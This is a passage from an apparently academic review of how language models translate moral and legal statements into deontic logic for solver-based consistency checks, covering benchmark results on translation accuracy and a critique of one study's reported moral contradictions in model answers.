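One of the statements was "I left from the prison without checking out". The model guessed a violation of authority and supplied the premises that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps everyone safe. The solver could not complete the proof because no premise connected leaving with disobedience. In the next round, the model added several premises, including that leaving without permission can be disobedience. The proof then succeeded, and the system dropped the unneeded premises.

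After three rounds, the share of valid explanations rose from 40.4% to 65.1% for 166 easier statements, and from 31.7% to 55.2% for 145 harder ones. People who examined a sample of the invalid explanations judged that 82.1% could be repaired by adding a plausible premise, so missing premises were the main obstacle.

However, "valid" here means that the solver derived the violation the model had guessed, whether or not the premises were true. The solver also adds connections by matching similar terms. In one proof, about someone who lifted their parents' credit cards, it matched "their credit cards" with "lifting credit card without permission" at a similarity of 0.81. It then derived theft, breaking the law and disobedience. The proof did not use the verb "lifted", so the same steps would also conclude that someone who gave the cards back had committed theft.

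*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGOS, a system that uses the solver to guide the search. ARGOS tries to determine whether a claim is true or false given some premises. If the solver cannot decide, it lists the simple statements that already follow. A language model takes one or two of these and completes a rule of the form "if these are true, then …". The same model scores how true the rule seems without context and how relevant it is. If both scores exceed 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule and runs the solver again. It can also ask the model to answer directly, and accepts the answer if enough attempts agree.

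One example is a children's worksheet question about whether the arctic fox turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun. The solver cannot answer it without a rule linking white fur to reflecting light. For the dinner guest, an analyst could start a rule with "I eat the roast", which A3 requires, and the model might complete it with "animals have suffered".

A person reviewed 50 rules proposed by Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and found that the system had correctly judged whether a rule was common sense in 76% of cases. The scores were not well calibrated, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that about 80% of rules with that score are true.

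ARGOS also assumes that the premises are consistent with common sense. Under this assumption, Cotnareanu and colleagues prove that the answer does not depend on which commonsense rules the search finds. An analyst checking consistency cannot make that assumption, because the check is meant to test whether the commitments fit the facts. If they don't fit, one selection of true rules may prove a claim and another may prove its negation. ARGOS stops at the first proof, but the analyst would have to keep searching.

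### A solver test for dilemmas

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used Z3 to test dilemmas from novels, and they included the factual premises that connect the duties in the description of the situation, *P*. A dilemma passes if *P* is satisfiable with each of the duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂, separately but not with both together. The researchers also had a model invent dilemmas. Of the first batch of 130, 101 passed. In 20 others, a person could fulfill both duties. One had a syntax error, and in the other eight, one of the duties was impossible by itself, mostly because it contradicted a fact in the situation.

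The instructions to the model that extracted dilemmas from the novels include a worked example about a man who steals bread for a starving child. *P* contains three facts: the child is starving (*c*), the man has no legal means of getting food (¬*l*), and he has stolen the bread (*b*). *D*₁ is *c*→*b* and *D*₂ is ¬*b*. This example fails the test because *P* contains *b* and so contradicts *D*₂. It passes if we delete *b* from *P*, but ¬*l* is still unnecessary, because *D*₁ requires the man to steal whenever the child is starving, even if he could buy the bread.

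A better encoding states the connecting premise explicitly. Let *D*₁ be *n*, "the child eats", and let *P* contain ¬*l* (the man has no legal means) and *n*→(*l*∨*b*) (the child eats only if the man has legal means or steals). This version passes. If we replace ¬*l* with *l*, Z3 finds a way to fulfill both duties, as it should.

The instructions also suggest writing the duties as a statement and its negation when the two values conflict. Such a pair is inconsistent even without facts about the story, and it passes whenever *P* implies neither the statement nor its negation. Z3 exposes these cases by returning "unsat" when run on *D*₁ and *D*₂ without *P*.

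The same model wrote *P* and the duties, so *P* could exclude a compromise that the story allows. The bread example resembles Jean Valjean's theft in *Les Misérables*. Valjean later admits to himself that people would probably have given him the loaf if he had asked. If he is right, ¬*l* is false and he had a way out of the conflict, but the encoding would still pass the test. A partial safeguard is to have another person or model write *P* after reading the passage but not the duties. The test also treats both duties as absolute, so it cannot show whether one outweighs the other, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge.

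They trained a small model to argue, using the dilemmas. It became more "consistent" only in that reordering the options changed its verdict less often (in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%). Its moral judgment did not improve.

### Disputed and probable bridges

Many people who accept A1 and still eat meat would deny F1. They might say that the pig is already dead and that leaving one portion uneaten won't save another. Suppose a supplier raises enough pigs for 100 more roasts each time a shop sells another 100. Then only one in every 100 purchases changes how many pigs are raised. A buyer who can't tell which purchase that is has a 1% chance of causing 100 times the suffering behind one roast. On average, this is the same as if each purchase caused the suffering behind one roast. But F1 is 99% likely to be false if it is read as a claim about what this particular purchase causes.

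Whether there is a conflict depends on what A1 means. McConnell describes a similar choice within act utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences. Some utilitarians judge an act by its actual consequences and others by its foreseeable ones, weighted by probability. If A1 forbids only causing suffering, the buyer probably does not violate it. If it also forbids risking suffering, the translator needs a different atom for *s*, and the new bridge, that buying the roast risks serious suffering, is much harder to deny. A guest may instead object to taking part in a cruel practice at all, whether or not one purchase makes a difference. It is worth asking the speaker which meaning they intend before collecting evidence on supply chains.

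Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother, raises the same question. According to the entry on moral dilemmas, some say his duty depends on whether he would make a difference in the war. Others think the two obligations are equally strong and uncertainty about this is irrelevant.

Whether a bridge is true is separate from whether the speaker believes it. If F1 is true, a guest who sincerely rejects it is wrong about farming but still has consistent views. In an example of McConnell's, Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll, and the only shop that sells them has one left. Neither knows about the other's promise, so neither has inconsistent beliefs, although they can't both keep their word. If the translator uses a single operator O for both parents, their duties combine in KD into an obligation to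 buy two dolls, which leads to a contradiction. McConnell argues that combining duties in this way, called agglomeration, makes no sense across agents because no one person can choose an act that takes two people. Using separate operators for Sally and Frank avoids the contradiction.

When a bridge is only probable, the analyst should report the conflict as conditional on it. Suppose the analyst has settled the wording of A1 and gives F1 a probability of 0.9 and F2 a probability of 0.8. The probability that F1 and F2 are both true is 0.72 if they are independent, and between 0.7 and 0.8 however they are related. The analyst can report that A1 and A2 conflict if F1 and F2 are both true, and that this condition is 70% to 80% likely to hold. This figure measures confidence in the facts, not how badly the commitments clash. The overall probability of conflict may be higher if other bridges lead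 to the same conflict.

Even if every bridge given to the solver is above some probability threshold, they may be unlikely to all be true. Ten independent bridges with a probability of 0.9 each have only a 35% chance of all being true. The accepted bridges can even contradict one another. For each of the 100 buyers, "this purchase changes nothing" is 99% likely, so a program with a 95% threshold would accept all 100 statements. It would also accept that one of the purchases makes the supplier raise more pigs. The solver would then return "unsat" before anyone had entered a moral commitment. To avoid this, the analyst can have the solver find which sets of bridges produce a conflict and then calculate their probabilities.

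## How accurately language models translate norms

A translator of norms has to choose atoms for the acts and circumstances in a text, then combine them into formulas with the right connectives, quantifiers and deontic operators. A reader can check a formula by comparing it with the sentence it translates, but to check an atom they also need to look at every other sentence that mentions the same act or circumstance.

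Suppose someone says, "You must keep your promise to Sam", and later, "You don't have to do what you told Sam you would do." A model that translates the sentences separately might write O*k* for the first and ¬O*d* for the second. These formulas share no atom, so a solver cannot find a conflict between them. If the model uses *k* in both, the formulas contradict each other. That translation is right only if telling Sam amounted to a promise, and people often say what they are going to do without promising it. A model can therefore miss a real contradiction by using different atoms for the same act, or introduce a false one by reusing an atom for a different act.

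### Australian rules on complaints

The most detailed measurements come from law. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, which regulates how phone companies handle complaints. One motivation was that manual translation is slow, with an experienced coder reportedly managing only four or five pages a day. One model split the text into short passages, and other models turned these into rules of defeasible deontic logic, following step-by-step instructions with three worked examples. The test covered 22 passages.

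The researchers asked six questions about the output:

1. Do the rules cover everything in the passage?
2. Is the rule well formed?
3. Does the passage support the rule, and does the rule add something that the others don't already express?
4. Does the rule have the right label (obligation, permission or prohibition), with any negations in the right place?
5. Are its conditions right, with none missing and none superfluous?
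6. Do its atoms have meaningful names, and does it reuse existing atoms where appropriate?

Question 1 applies to the whole passage, and the others apply to each rule. A rule that fails one of questions 2 to 6 also fails the later ones. Each rule's score is the share of those five questions it passes. The passage's score is the average of its rules' scores, halved if the answer to question 1 is no.

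For example, one passage allows a supplier to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. A model that writes these permissions perfectly but omits the general ban on closing complaints scores 0.5. If a model writes that the supplier must close the complaint when the customer consents, that rule passes only questions 2 and 3 and scores 0.4.

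An early prompt led the models to confuse permission and obligation. But in the experiments that Horner and colleagues compared with earlier work, the models labeled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. An older system based on parsing rules had labeled 47 of 49 correctly.

Whole rules were harder to translate. The researchers compared the models' output with an expert translation containing 69 atoms and 52 rules. A rule counted as a full match if its conditions and conclusion both had the same meaning as those of an expert rule. Precision is the share of the model's rules that match an expert rule, and recall is the share of expert rules that the model matched.

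| Model and method | Atoms produced | Rules produced | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 93 | 57 | 36 | 63.16% | 69.23% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 77 | 47 | 32 | 68.09% | 61.54% |
| GPT-4o, all passages in one prompt | 64 | 36 | 29 | 80.56% | 55.77% |
| GPT-4o after extra training | 71 | 45 | 36 | 80.00% | 69.23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 chooses atoms, GPT-4o writes rules | 72 | 44 | 29 | 65.91% | 55.77% |

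GPT-4o reached the highest precision, 80.56%, when it was given all the passages together, but it wrote only 36 rules and so missed many of the experts' rules. The extra training, on 44 other passages from the same expert translation, gave nearly the same precision and the highest recall, 69.23%, which still left about three in ten expert rules without a full match.

The models also didn't have to rank the rules, because Horner and colleagues left out priorities, saying that few occur in these passages. But the passage about closing complaints seems to need a priority. The ban on closing complaints and the permission to close them with consent have opposite conclusions, so the permission works as an exception only if it outranks the ban.

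### Too many atoms

The experts used a single atom, resolvable15Days, for every mention in the code of resolving a complaint within 15 days. Most of the models invented a new name in each passage, such as resolveIn15Days, resolvedBy15Days or cannotResolveIn15Days. They regularly reused only "complaint", which the prompt had told them to use. The newer reasoning models were the worst at reusing atoms; o3 produced 93 and o4-mini 96.

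Some of the names hide a negation. A translator who writes cannotResolveIn15Days as a separate atom, instead of ¬resolvable15Days, allows a complaint to be both resolvable and not resolvable within 15 days. Cross-references caused a similar problem. For the rule about closing complaints, models created suitable atoms meaning that the supplier had complied with clause (c), (d) or (e), but didn't use them when translating those clauses, so no rule could establish that the supplier had complied.

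Horner and colleagues tried three ways to encourage reuse:

- They included all the earlier passages and translations in the prompt. The scores fell slightly, perhaps because the additional text distracted the models.
- They listed only the atoms from earlier passages. The models reused them more often but also put them where they didn't belong.
- They gave the models all the passages at once. Reuse increased a little, but the models merged facts that needed separate rules.

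In another experiment, one model chose the atoms and a second model wrote the rules. The results hardly depended on which model wrote the rules, so Horner and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from the choice of atoms. This evidence is indirect, because the rule-writing models may all have made the same mistakes. But the duplicated names also suggest that atoms are the weak point. The researchers propose grouping similar atoms before writing rules and asking a model which ones to merge.

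### How often experts agree

A model's score against an expert translation is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts would produce the same translation. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to translate sections of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as parody and news reporting. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and drafted a shared list of atoms, then worked alone on three other sections.

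The average similarity of their translations rose from 4.27% to 57.64%. The shared list was the main difference between the two weeks, but the sections also changed, so some of the increase may be due to easier text. Horner and colleagues cite a more detailed breakdown of the same experiment:

| | Atoms, exact match | Atoms, same meaning | Rules, exact match | Rules, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
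| No shared atoms | 0–10% | about 50% | 0% | about 3% |
| Shared atoms | 30–56% | 85% | 10–30% | 26–53% |

Without a shared vocabulary, the coders almost never wrote rules with the same meaning. Even with one, they agreed on about half of the rules at best. Some of their difficulties came from vague terms, ambiguous sentence structures and non-exhaustive lists in the statute.

GPT-4o's precision of about 80% can't be fairly compared with the coders' lower agreement, because the texts and measures differ. The trained version of GPT-4o had also learned from the same translation that served as the standard, while the coders had no such translation to imitate.

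A model can also differ from the expert translation without being wrong. One passage requires a supplier to explain how it prioritizes complaints if a customer is dissatisfied with the timeframes or wants a complaint treated as urgent. The expert translation covers only the first case. Some models added rules for the second, and the comparison counted these rules as errors. For another passage, the models typically wrote six detailed rules where the experts had written three. Each expert rule could match only one of a model's rules, so the extra rules reduced precision.

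### DeonticBench: scoring the answers

Researchers can test translations without choosing a single correct one by checking whether the formulas lead to the right answer. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each question comes with the relevant rules and the facts of a case. A model must calculate an amount of money or choose between two answers, such as whether an immigration appeal succeeds. It can answer directly or write a Prolog program that combines the rules and facts, and a solver then runs the program.

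The table shows the best scores on a smaller set of hard questions. For questions whose answer is an amount of money, the score is the percentage of answers within one dollar of the correct amount. For the other questions, it is macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to each of the two possible answers.

| Task (number of hard questions) | Best score with a program | Best score without one |
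|---|---|---|
| Tax owed (35) | 44.4 (o3) | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Baggage fees (80) | 90.8 (o3) | 37.8 (o3) |
| Whether a claim about tax follows (30) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Immigration appeals (28) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law (78) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The question sets are small, so the scores are imprecise. For o3's 44.4 on tax owed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29 to 60. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. On baggage fees, o3 scored 90.8 when the prompt included example programs and 18.5 when it didn't. Writing a program clearly helped with baggage fees, but the best scores on immigration appeals and on claims about tax came from answering directly.

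Dou and colleagues then examined the hard questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt, and compared the models' programs with reference programs. "Wrong rule" means that the program applied the wrong statute, subsection or fee table. "Wrong fact" means that it applied the right rule but misstated the case, for example by giving the wrong tax filing status. These are the figures for prompts that included examples (not every row adds up to 100%):

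| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Wrong calculation | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| Whether a claim about tax follows | 55% | 45% | – | – |
| Baggage fees | – | – | 100% | – |
| Immigration appeals | 42.6% | 11.5% | – | 42.3% |
| Housing law | 96.8% | – | – | 3.2% |

Faulty code was rare except in immigration cases. Most errors came from programs that ran but gave wrong answers because the model had misread the law or the case, or had miscalculated. A translation therefore deserves little trust just because a solver accepts it.

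A right answer is also limited evidence that a program has the right rule, because a program with the wrong rule has a fair chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The reference programs have the same problem. A language model wrote them, and Dou and colleagues kept those that ran and gave the known answer, although people also checked a sample. Each program also needs to handle only one case, so its atoms need not match those in any other program. A model could do well on DeonticBench and still use different atoms for the same act in two commitments.

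### Why some scores are above 95%

Findings from the argument reconstruction engine GAAR seem to contradict these results. Ryu and colleagues had a human expert check 209 pairs of sentences and formulas from GAAR, and the expert judged 99.0% correct. GAAR's translator was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored only 21.9 on tax owed in DeonticBench when it wrote Prolog programs without being given examples.

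Most of the difference is due to the task. By the time GAAR translates a sentence, the model has already done much of the interpretation by turning the original argument into a list of explicit premises. GAAR's expert could accept any formula that fitted its sentence, whereas Horner and colleagues looked for the atoms and rules that their experts had chosen. GAAR also uses first-order logic, which has no operators for obligation and permission. Each argument has its own list of symbols, so the 99.0% doesn't measure whether two arguments use the same atom for the same act.

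An average reconstruction in GAAR's dataset has about eight premises and a conclusion. If a model mistranslates 1% of sentences and its errors are independent, it would translate all nine correctly about 91% of the time. For a list of 100 commitments, that chance would fall to 37%.

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tests formula writing on its own by giving a model a sentence, such as "Only humans will run," and a key that assigns a letter to each property, relation and name. The model has to return one formula, and Z3 checks whether it is logically equivalent to the correct one, so differences in style don't matter. Half of the 600 sentences use ordinary English words, and the other half use nonsense words in the style of Lewis Carroll, such as "Only borogoves will whiffle."

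| Model | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 14% |

Nonsense words made little difference, which suggests that the models followed the sentence structure instead of guessing from the words' usual meanings. About half of the errors across all the models were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, which a program that only checks syntax would miss.

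Taken with the results on telecommunications rules, these scores suggest that choosing atoms is now a bigger problem than writing formulas. The model o3 wrote 95.3% of the formulas correctly when it had a key, but only 63% of its rules fully matched the experts' when it had to find its own atoms. The comparison is rough because the *LogicSkills* sentences are short and artificial, and although they include nested phrases, such as "Every human saw a donkey that saw it", they contain no obligations, permissions or exceptions.

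In *VeriTrans*, Liu and colleagues (2026) also supplied the atoms, but they scored the solver's verdict. Their system used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate 2,100 specifications into propositional logic, and the solver then gave the right verdict in 94.46% of cases. It was right about 99.81% of the satisfiable specifications but only 89.13% of the inconsistent ones, so translation errors hid conflicts far more often than they created them. A correct verdict does not show that the formulas are correct, because a satisfiable set will often remain satisfiable when one of its sentences is mistranslated.

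### When "should" doesn't express a duty

The perfect accuracy on the telecommunications code may not carry over to everyday speech. The code introduces its duties with phrases such as "A Supplier must take the following actions", so a model that only looks for "must" would label many of them correctly. Moral language is less regular. "You should take an umbrella" is usually advice, while "I'm her father, so I pick her up from school" can express a duty without "must" or "should".

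Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested how strongly models rely on these words. They took 445 sentences about duties from one dataset and 445 commonsense scenarios, which they treated as involving no obligation, from another. They asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", before and after adding "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". The table gives the share of sentences that the models judged deontic.

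| Model | Duties, no added word | Duties, added word | Commonsense, no added word | Commonsense, added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6% | 93% | 1% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 54% |

GPT-4o's answers depended almost entirely on the added word, while people's answers depended on it less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding such a word raised people's average rating of the commonsense sentences from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's rating from 0.10 to 4.90.

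The question's wording probably explains part of this effect, because a linguist might call any sentence with this kind of "must" deontic, whether or not the duty is real. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o classified almost none of the commonsense sentences that way, with or without the added word. The low score for duties is also partly reasonable, because a sentence such as "I update their emergency contact info at school" only describes what a parent does.

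Even so, a translator has to decide which of these sentences get the obligation operator O. A model told only to "mark the obligations" may label advice as a duty and miss duties that the speaker takes for granted. Better prompts reduce the first error. When Park and colleagues added four labeled examples and asked for reasons, six models labeled an average of 28% of commonsense sentences as obligations, down from 88%. The models still recognized 95% of the duties, though the sentences expressing those duties all contained an added word. The experiment tested only labels, so the effect on complete formulas is unknown.

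### Newer models and moral texts

All of these figures are for models that the best systems of late 2026 have overtaken. Horner and colleagues, *LogicSkills* and the study of keyword bias all tested models from 2024 and 2025. DeonticBench includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GAAR's 99.0% is also for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Nair and colleagues' policy tests give some indirect evidence about a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote the answer set programs for them. Its program for baggage fees worked much better than its program for income tax. Newer models will probably write better formulas and may also keep better track of atoms across a long document. But they cannot remove experts' disagreement about what a text means, so their match with any one expert translation may stay well below 100%.

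Very little of the evidence concerns moral text, and none of these studies gives an error rate for translating a person's moral commitments into deontic logic. The rules in the studies cover phone companies, copyright, tax, baggage, housing and immigration, and the *LogicSkills* sentences are about donkeys and borogoves. Ryu and colleagues' sample comes from debates, some of them about moral questions, but they don't report a separate figure for those. Farjami and colleagues translated bioethical arguments and measured how many they could prove, not how many formulas were faithful. The study of keyword bias uses moral scenarios but contains no translations.

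The rates for legal text may be higher or lower than those for moral statements. Moral statements are usually shorter than statutes and seldom refer to numbered clauses. But speakers leave their terms undefined and their exceptions unstated, and they may call the same act "lying" in one sentence and "being tactful" in another. That makes it harder to choose and reuse atoms, which was already the main difficulty with the telecommunications code.

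Translations of moral commitments are easier to check than translations of law in one respect, because a person who holds a commitment can usually say what they meant by it. Horner and colleagues point out that only a court can give the authoritative interpretation of a legal provision, and courts do so only for provisions that come up in a dispute. To measure a model's accuracy on moral commitments, researchers could ask the people who hold them whether two sentences describe the same act, and count how often the model's atoms match their answers.

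## How mistranslation creates false conflicts and hides real ones

Suppose a speaker says that it is wrong to lie to a friend. If the translator writes that it is wrong to lie to anyone, the solver will report a false conflict when the speaker approves of lying to a burglar. If the translator writes that it is wrong to lie to an old friend, the solver will miss a real conflict when the speaker approves of lying to a new friend.

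The reason is that "anyone" makes the formula too strong and "old friend" makes it too weak. Let *A* be the right formula and *A*′ the one the translator wrote, and assume the other formulas are correct. If *A*′ is too strong, it implies *A*, so any situation that makes *A*′ and the other formulas true also makes *A* true. The error can therefore create a false conflict but cannot hide a real one. If *A*′ is too weak, *A* implies *A*′, and by the same reasoning the error can hide a real conflict but cannot create a false one. Some errors can do either, such as reversing the arrow when translating "Only the guilty deserve punishment".

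Using one atom for two meanings in effect adds a premise that they always have the same truth value, so it can only create false conflicts. Using two atoms for one meaning leaves out a premise of this kind, so it can only hide real conflicts.

### Errors that create conflicts

In each row of this table, the two statements are compatible but the formulas are inconsistent in standard deontic logic (KD).

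| Error | First statement | Second statement | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom for two meanings | Employers must not discriminate. | Employers must discriminate between good and bad applications. | O¬*d* and O*d* |
| Dropped qualifier | You must not open Ann's letter without her permission. | Ann has agreed, so you may open it. | O¬*o* and P*o* |
| Generic read as universal | Breaking promises is wrong. | I wasn't wrong to break my promise to Tom when my son was hurt. | ∀*x*(B*x*→W*x*), B*t* and ¬W*t* |
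| "May" becomes "must" | You may keep the gift. | You may give it away. | O*k* and O¬*k* |

(B*x* means "*x* breaks a promise", W*x* "*x* is wrong" and *t* "what I did to Tom".)

The checklist for judging translations in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes the related errors of stating a possibility as fact and writing "every" when the original sentence is about particular individuals. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) warns that a model can also invent a premise. An invented premise makes the set stronger, so it too can create false conflicts but not hide real ones.

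### Errors that hide conflicts

Here the two statements conflict, but the solver returns "sat".

| Error | First statement | Second statement | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two atoms for one meaning | You must not gossip about Ann. | You may talk about Ann behind her back. | O¬*g* and P*t* |
| Condition too narrow | It is wrong to hurt animals for fun. | Bullfights hurt bulls for fun, but there's nothing wrong with them. | The first formula covers only pets. |
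| Omitted sentence | A nurse must tell nobody about a patient's illness. | Of course, she has to tell the patient's wife. | The second statement has no formula. |

*Instruct, Not Answer* gives a minimal example of one meaning split over two atoms, in which a model writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. In their KD prompt for ethical cases, Farjami and colleagues tell the model to reuse a proposition when sentences refer to the same action or concept. This helps prevent such splits, but the model still has to decide whether gossiping about Ann is the same as talking about her behind her back.

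*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that models sometimes omit part of a statement or write a formula that fits only the common cases. Both errors usually make the translation too weak. The paper also mentions overreach, which makes the translation too strong.

The effect of an error also depends on the sentence. Dropping a qualifier from a prohibition makes it stronger, but dropping "to patients" from "Some lies to patients are permissible" makes it weaker, so it no longer contradicts "No lie to a patient is permissible".

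### When a contradiction counts as a translation error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) bases its list of errors partly on an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students. That analysis and a later one of language models' errors looked at single statements. For sets of statements, the paper adds omission, fabrication and "induced contradiction", where the translated premises are inconsistent. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a test for such contradictions, in which a program replaces the conclusion with "False" and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the premises contradict one another.

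It makes sense to treat a contradiction as a translation error when the original text is supposed to be consistent, such as an explanation of why one sentence follows from another. Someone checking moral commitments can't assume consistency, because the speaker may really hold contradictory views, and automatically repairing the translation would hide the contradiction.

Every faulty translation in the two tables would run, so the solver would give no warning. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) counts such errors separately from translations that fail to run. To find them, a reader needs a list of what each atom stands for, but *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines the task in a way that allows a translation to omit this list.

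### How often do language models contradict themselves?

Nokhiz and colleagues published their keys and formulas along with the models' answers, so readers can check the conflicts they reported. They used four scenarios:

- Someone tells their mother, who has dementia and is dying, that her late husband is at the grocery store.
- A library manager chooses between busy branches and small ones.
- A hospital director funds a palliative care wing for 10 dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year.
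- A company's rules require it to fire an employee who has shown remorse.

For each scenario, they wrote three questions each in the spirit of deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics, without naming the theory. They put these 36 prompts to three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model gave three answers per scenario and theory, so there were three pairs to compare in every set of answers and 108 pairs in all.

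| Theory | Pairs counted as conflicting | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% |
| All | 19 of 108 | 18% |

These shares come from adding up the results for each scenario. The paper gives averages of 22% for utilitarianism and 13.75% for virtue ethics, which don't match its own figures. Its headline conflict rate of up to 78% comes from the deontological questions about the mother with dementia, where 7 of 9 pairs counted as conflicting.

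The first worked example is one of those seven pairs. Llama said in one answer that the moral correctness of the choice depends on the motivations and consequences. In another, it said that this depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm, and on considering the long-term consequences. The formulas are:

- *M*↔*B*
- *M*↔O(*W*∧*E*)

*M* stands for the moral correctness of the choice, *B* for basing the decision on motivations and consequences, *W* for weighing honesty against harm, and *E* for considering the long-term consequences. Together, the formulas imply *B*↔O(*W*∧*E*). Nokhiz and colleagues object that the two sides differ in meaning, because *B* describes a state of affairs and O(*W*∧*E*) states an obligation, and they count the pair as a conflict.

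But the two formulas can both be true, for example, when *M* and *B* are true and *W* and *E* are true in every ideal world. All eleven formulas for the two answers can be true together, even if we add that the lie is told. The odd equivalence is a good reason to suspect the translation, but it is not a contradiction.

The conflict probably comes from translating "depends on" as ↔. "Whether we should swim depends on the tide and the weather" doesn't mean that we should swim if and only if we consider the tide and the weather. In their virtue ethics example, Nokhiz and colleagues avoid this problem by translating "depends on" with a separate predicate, Dep(*x*, *y*). With that predicate, Llama's two answers would name different things that matter, and both could be right. All three of Llama's conflicts in this scenario rely on ↔. *M* may also merge two meanings, because one question was whether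 lying is morally correct and the other was whether telling the truth is.

### The other reported conflicts

All 19 pairs of formulas that the paper cites as conflicting are satisfiable as printed. This is a strict test, because many formulas are conditionals, and a solver can make a conditional true by making its "if" part false. The researchers clearly meant some of these conditions to hold, and they often state further assumptions in their explanations. A fairer test is to identify which premises would produce a contradiction and check whether the answers support them.

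One pair about the mother does become inconsistent when we add the conditions. GPT-OSS wrote in one answer that a strict Kantian ethic would condemn any lie, and in another that Kantian ethics recognizes diminished autonomy, so the duty to preserve dignity can override strict honesty. Let *k* be "a Kantian ethic applies", *l* "someone lies to her", *c* "her capacity is diminished" and *r* "someone preserves her dignity". The formulas are *k*→F*l* and (*k*∧*c*∧O*r*)→P*l*. If *k*, *c* and O*r* are all true, lying is both prohibited and permitted.

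However, *k* stands for a strict Kantian ethic in the first formula and for Kantian ethics generally in the second. GPT-OSS may have described Kant inconsistently, but it was reporting what Kantians think, and in both answers it concluded that the lie was defensible. A study of a model's own moral views should probably not count this as a contradiction.

Three other pairs depend on treating "possible" as "merely possible". One Mistral answer was that respecting the mother's right to the truth is essential, and another was that telling her the truth "may be seen as an ethical duty". Nokhiz and colleagues wrote the first as an obligation and used ◇, the possibility operator, in the second. They argue that an unconditional obligation can't also be a mere possibility. But ◇*p* means only that *p* is true in at least one possible world, so it is compatible with *p* being true in all of them. In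 another of these pairs, one Llama answer was that funding the children's wing "may not be morally correct", and the other was that prioritizing it shows "a flawed moral calculus". Both answers criticize the same choice, the first more cautiously.

The library example shows how an unstated premise and a change from "may" to "must" can work together. Under the utilitarian questions, Llama called funding small rural branches "morally justifiable" and, later in the same answer, "morally correct". In another answer, it said that prioritizing busy branches could be considered morally justifiable from a utilitarian perspective. Let *d* be funding the small branches and *b* prioritizing the busy ones. The paper translates the first answer as O*d*. The second answer's formulas include the conditional that if prioritizing busy branches may benefit more people, then ◇◇*b*. Suppose that it may. A contradiction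 then takes three more steps:

1. Read ◇◇*b* as P*b*, since ◇◇*b* means only that *b* is possible.
2. Add □(*d*→¬*b*), the premise that the two policies exclude each other.
3. Derive O¬*b* from O*d* and this premise. O¬*b* contradicts P*b*.

The scenario presents the policies as alternatives, which makes the premise in step 2 understandable, but a library could split its budget, and several answers in the study recommend doing so. More importantly, "morally justifiable" usually means permissible. If we write P*d* instead of O*d*, the formulas are satisfiable even if the policies exclude each other, because two incompatible acts can both be permissible. "Morally correct" gives some support to O*d*, but it can also mean that an act is acceptable.

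### Real conflicts that the formulas don't show

Some of the reported conflicts are probably real. One of GPT-OSS's answers to the utilitarian questions about the remorseful employee was that letting the employee stay can be morally correct if there are rigorous safeguards. Another was that firing the employee is the ethically sound choice, and that even a compassionate exception would undermine trust. Let *f* be "the company fires the employee" and *g* be "there are rigorous safeguards". A direct translation would be *g*→P¬*f* and O*f*. If *g* is true, these are inconsistent, because P¬*f* is the negation of O*f*.

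This assumes that "the sound choice" means the only acceptable one, which seems reasonable here. The paper instead compares the consequences of keeping the employee, such as preserving the rule's integrity in one answer and eroding fairness in the other. The cited formulas represent these consequences with separate atoms, so they are satisfiable. Nokhiz and colleagues seem to have identified a real conflict, but their formulas don't prove it.

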